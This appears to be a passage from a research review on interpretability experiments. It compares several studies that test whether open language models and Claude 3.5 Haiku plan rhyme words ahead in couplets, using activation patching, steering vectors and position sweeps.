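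They then swapped the rhyme itself on couplets that a model had rhymed successfully. They multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injected the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their normal activation. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% with vowel-only rhymes. These rates probably underestimate how much the rhyme features matter, because Qwen-3 often represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the automatic search for rhyme features missed many of these.

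Ma and Rui used activation patching on 14 models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B. They compared pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". When they copied the activation vector at "fear" to the position of "fright", the models often ended the next line with a rhyme for "fear", such as "appear". Copying in a vector of zeros, or one from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced such a rhyme, so damage to the model does not explain the effect.

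These results show that the end of the first line controls the rhyme, but a model that doesn't plan ahead would show the same effect. As with the city vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, an early replacement is much like typing a different word, and the model could use that word only when it produces the rhyme. Intervening at the line break is more informative because the token there is the same in every poem, so the model must have moved any rhyme information found there.

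### Whether the line break carries the rhyme

Ma and Rui therefore repeated the replacement at the line break. The table shows how often the second line ended with the other rhyme when they replaced one token's vectors in every layer. Each percentage comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of five pairs of lines.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
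| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B is the exception. When Ma and Rui replaced its vector in one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in early layers but lost most of its influence around layer 30. The line break took over at about the same depth, and its influence peaked at 63% at layer 33. So attention copies the rhyme to the line break, and later words get it from there. A similar handoff limited country swaps in Gemma-3-4B-it.

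They traced this copying to attention heads, which they ranked by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top three heads did almost nothing, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word and let the change reach the line break through those five heads alone. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs at the line break. These percentages are rough because there were only five pairs of lines. The 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%.

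*What's the plan?* finds nearly the same result using steering vectors. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In those two models, the effect was slightly weaker than at the last word, probably because some information about the rhyme passes from the last word to later positions without going through the line break.

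In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that attend to both places throughout the second line but affect the next word mainly towards the line's end. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a steered run, without otherwise steering the model, recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. One couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The model normally writes that the building stood for years "enduring every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it prefers "sun and rain".

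Gemma, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, holds information about the rhyme at the line break, but that information may be less specific. In Haiku, the features there stand for particular words. The tests in Gemma exchange one rhyme sound for another, so the line break may hold only a requirement to end on a word like *fear*, and the model may not yet have chosen the word. This could still be planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which allows the plan to be a concept rather than a specific word, but only if the requirement also shapes the rest of the line.

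### Position sweeps and random directions

Lindsey and colleagues' strongest evidence that the model plans its rhyme at the line break comes from a position sweep, in which they intervened at each token in turn. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the sweep on four small open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) using public CLTs. The prompts were four-line poems missing their last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage", which the model would normally complete with a word that rhymes with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token position in turn, at eight strengths.

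In seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, the intervention worked at exactly one position, as it had in Haiku, but the position was different. In six combinations it was the final token of the prompt, directly before the missing word, and in the other it was one token earlier. Intervening at any of the three line breaks had no effect. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps, each for one prompt and one injected feature. In all 247 sweeps with a detectable effect, the effect occurred at the final token.

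The effect varied widely. The injected word reached a probability of 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, which is enough to change what the model writes. In the five combinations that used Qwen3 models, the probability stayed below 1%, and in four of them below 0.001%.

A peak at the final token doesn't necessarily mean that the model chooses the rhyme there. The injected features push towards a particular word, and at the final token that push has a direct path to the output. Jacopin tested this with random controls on the three combinations with the largest effects. For each combination, the controls replaced the "around" feature or its equivalent with ten randomly chosen features and ten random directions of matching size.

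- The random features also had their greatest effect at the final token, each on whatever word it happened to promote. This was so in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen3.
- Their effects were tiny. The highest probability that any random feature gave its own word was 0.3%.
- No random draw raised the probability of the target word above 0.007% at any position.

The location of the peak is therefore a general property of steering a model's output, and only its height distinguishes the rhyme features from random ones. In Gemma and Llama, the rhyme feature's peak was hundreds of times as high as the best random feature's, or more, but in Qwen3 it was only four times as high. The same procedure produced no comparable peak in a version of Gemma with random weights.

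This casts some doubt on position sweeps in general, since a sharp peak is not by itself evidence of planning. The doubt is weaker for the sweep in Haiku, because the peak there was at the line break, six words before the rhyme. A direct push towards "green" at that position should make "green" more likely as the very next word.

Jacopin found this kind of push when the models still had a whole line to write. In this test, the prompt ended at the line break after the third line, and Jacopin intervened there while the model wrote the fourth. The effect was largest in Gemma 2 2B, where the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme six words later was unaffected. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

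The success rate in the same experiment is misleading because the intervention put the injected word, "around", into most of the lines, and a word rhymes with itself. Under the criterion set in advance, 38 of the 720 steered lines in Gemma ended with the injected rhyme, against 21 without steering. Among lines that do not contain "around", 17 ended with the new rhyme without steering and none did with it. Jacopin added this recount after seeing the results, so it is exploratory. The same check is useful for any experiment that injects a word and then looks for it in the output, including the 70% result in Haiku, though there the injected word usually came at the end of the line.

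### Replacing everything at the line break

These sweeps all depend on features from a CLT, and an injection can fail because the features are wrong. Jacopin therefore ran a last test without CLT features, on Gemma 2 2B. It used pairs of poems that are identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin replaced the vector at the line break after that word with the vector from the other poem, in every layer at once, and let the model write the fourth line.

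With the replacement, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The number of lines ending in the poem's own rhyme hardly changed. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines, so if the line break carries a usable plan in this model, it affects very few lines. Replacing one layer at a time gave almost the same result, with 10 lines ending in the other poem's rhyme.

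The vectors at the line break differed between the two poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so this position contained some information about the word that set the rhyme. Gemma 2 2B evidently did not use that information for the rhyme. In most of their models, Ma and Rui also found information that researchers could decode but the model did not use.

Two controls support the result. Replacing a vector with itself changed nothing, which shows that the procedure itself does no damage. Taking the vector from a poem with the same rhyme left the rhyming rate statistically unchanged. The main weakness is that the result covers a single small model, which rhymed on only 20% to 42% of the prompts. Jacopin could not run the test on Llama 3.2 1B because it rhymed in at most 8% of lines on these prompts.

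### Whether the earlier words prepare the rhyme

A model could choose its rhyme at the line break but write the rest of the line without leading up to it. *What's the plan?* tests for this by regenerating the last word. The researchers take a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and remove both its last word and the first line, so that the model no longer has a line to rhyme with. The model then completes the line. If the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, it should still often produce a word that ends in "-ick".

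Every model did so more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words of other rhyme families appeared. For lines written under steering, the rates for words in the new family were about as high. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering at the line break gave similar values to steering at the last word. This is the closest open models have come to the Haiku result, because steering at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

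The regeneration rate can't show how early the model started preparing the rhyme. A model with no plan could keep adding words until one that rhymes fits naturally and then end the line, which would make the last word fairly easy to guess from the words before it. A model could also look up the rhyme two words before the end and set up a stock phrase such as "in the night". Either behavior would raise the rate even if the model had no plan at the start of the line.

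Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of late lookup in Qwen-3. In their attribution graphs, the model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme features, which then promote a rhyming word. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the signalling features near the start of the line, every model except the smallest rhymed more than two words early. Some rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing those features cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed.

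To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and had the model complete both under the same steering. If the model had written the steered line to fit the new rhyme, it should have completed that line with the new rhyme more often than the normal one. But it produced the new rhyme about equally often from both. When the model completed the steered lines without steering, with the original first line still in the context, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

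Steering changed the earlier words, but the changed words didn't favour the new rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly resampled line did.

This test may miss weak preparation because the steering is strong. Suppose steering adds 5 to a rhyming word's score and a well-prepared line adds 1, while the best alternative scores 4. The rhyming word scores highest with or without the preparation, so the two versions look the same. The comparison without steering avoids this problem but restores the original first line, which favours the original rhyme. The regeneration test in *What's the plan?* uses neither the steering nor the first line, so it is more sensitive to small effects. The two findings are compatible if the words of a line favour the rhyme only slightly or only near its end.

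Some features in Qwen-3 14B suggest short-range planning of that kind. In a small minority of couplets, a feature that promotes a specific word, such as "night", is active shortly before the model writes a phrase leading up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen activated these features on fragments of children's stories. With the "night" feature active, the model wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night", where it had otherwise written that she saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "dream" feature active, models wrote phrases such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the preceding words to it.

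### Why the studies disagree

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to choose a rhyme word at the line break and compose the line to end on it, while most open models seem to retrieve the rhyme sound late in the line. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

**Model size.** Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models in that study, and within the Gemma-3 family only the largest model uses the line break. Hanna and Ameisen also found that forward planning improves with scale. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break, while Gemma2 9B, with about an eighth of the parameters, does. Something in how Google trains or builds its Gemma models probably matters too, but no study has identified it. Larger models also don't always show stronger effects. In Jacopin's experiments, Qwen3 0.6B responded more strongly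 than Qwen3 1.7B to the same interventions.

Some of the variation between model families may come from comparing them at a single steering strength. Jacopin found that the lengths of the mean-difference vectors from *What's the plan?* ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 changes the two models by very different amounts.

Jacopin notes that a plan could be present at the line break in a form that a small cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no feature for. The largest CLT in Jacopin's study had 2.5 million features, while Lindsey and colleagues had 30 million. This is a reasonable objection to the feature sweeps, but it doesn't apply to activation patching, which needs no features. Patching revealed nothing usable at the line break in Gemma 2 2B or in 13 of Ma and Rui's 14 models, so missing features can't explain why those models differ from Gemma-3-27B.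 They may still explain why Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only half of their poems.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace a finished rhyme back to the features that helped produce it, wherever in the prompt they were. Jacopin had no such graphs for the open CLTs and instead searched for features whose effect on the output favours a rhyming word. That search tends to find features that act just before a word appears, which are poorly suited to detecting an earlier plan. None of the features Jacopin suppressed was active at the final token, so "suppressing" them there only added a push in the direction opposite to theirs.

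Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in a 1B Llama model 59% of the time by replacing the vectors at the last word of the first line. Jacopin's sweep of Llama 3.2 1B also covered the last words of the earlier lines, but injecting features there had no effect. The tests used different poems and measures of success, but the feature injections seem to have missed a position that does control the rhyme. Their failure at the line break is therefore weak evidence that nothing there controls the rhyme. Replacing the whole vector gives much better evidence.

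The choice of feature can also change the result. When Jacopin replaced the injected feature in one Qwen3 model with another that pointed more directly at the target word, the word's probability rose by a factor of 33,860 instead of 3.5, but it still reached only 0.9%. Lindsey and colleagues give no steering strengths for their poems, so other researchers can't tell whether a weak result on an open model is due to the model or the settings.

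Ma and Rui counted only the rhyme at the end of the line, which can show forward planning but not backward planning. One of their successful patches made the model complete "The children laughed in bliss" with "until they all became a toy", which has the new rhyme but does little to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words before the rhyme favoured it and mostly found that they did not. *What's the plan?* applied a more sensitive test to a similar question and found that they did, in every model. Its claim that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards therefore depends on counting any such preference, however slight, as backward planning. The paper also treats the last word of the first line as a place where a model can hold a plan, although a model that improvises would depend on that word too.

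Differences in measurement and in the choice of features explain much of the disagreement over whether small models plan. They do not explain the conflicting results about the line break, since steering and patching both show that most open models make little use of it, while Gemma-3-27B does use it. Nobody has yet shown that the line break in an open model holds a particular word, as it does in Haiku. A direct test would take two first lines that end in the same sound but lead Gemma-3-27B to different rhyme words, and swap the vectors at their line breaks. If the vector contains only the sound, each second line should still end in its original word. If it contains a chosen word, the ending should change to the other word, and the words before it should change to fit.
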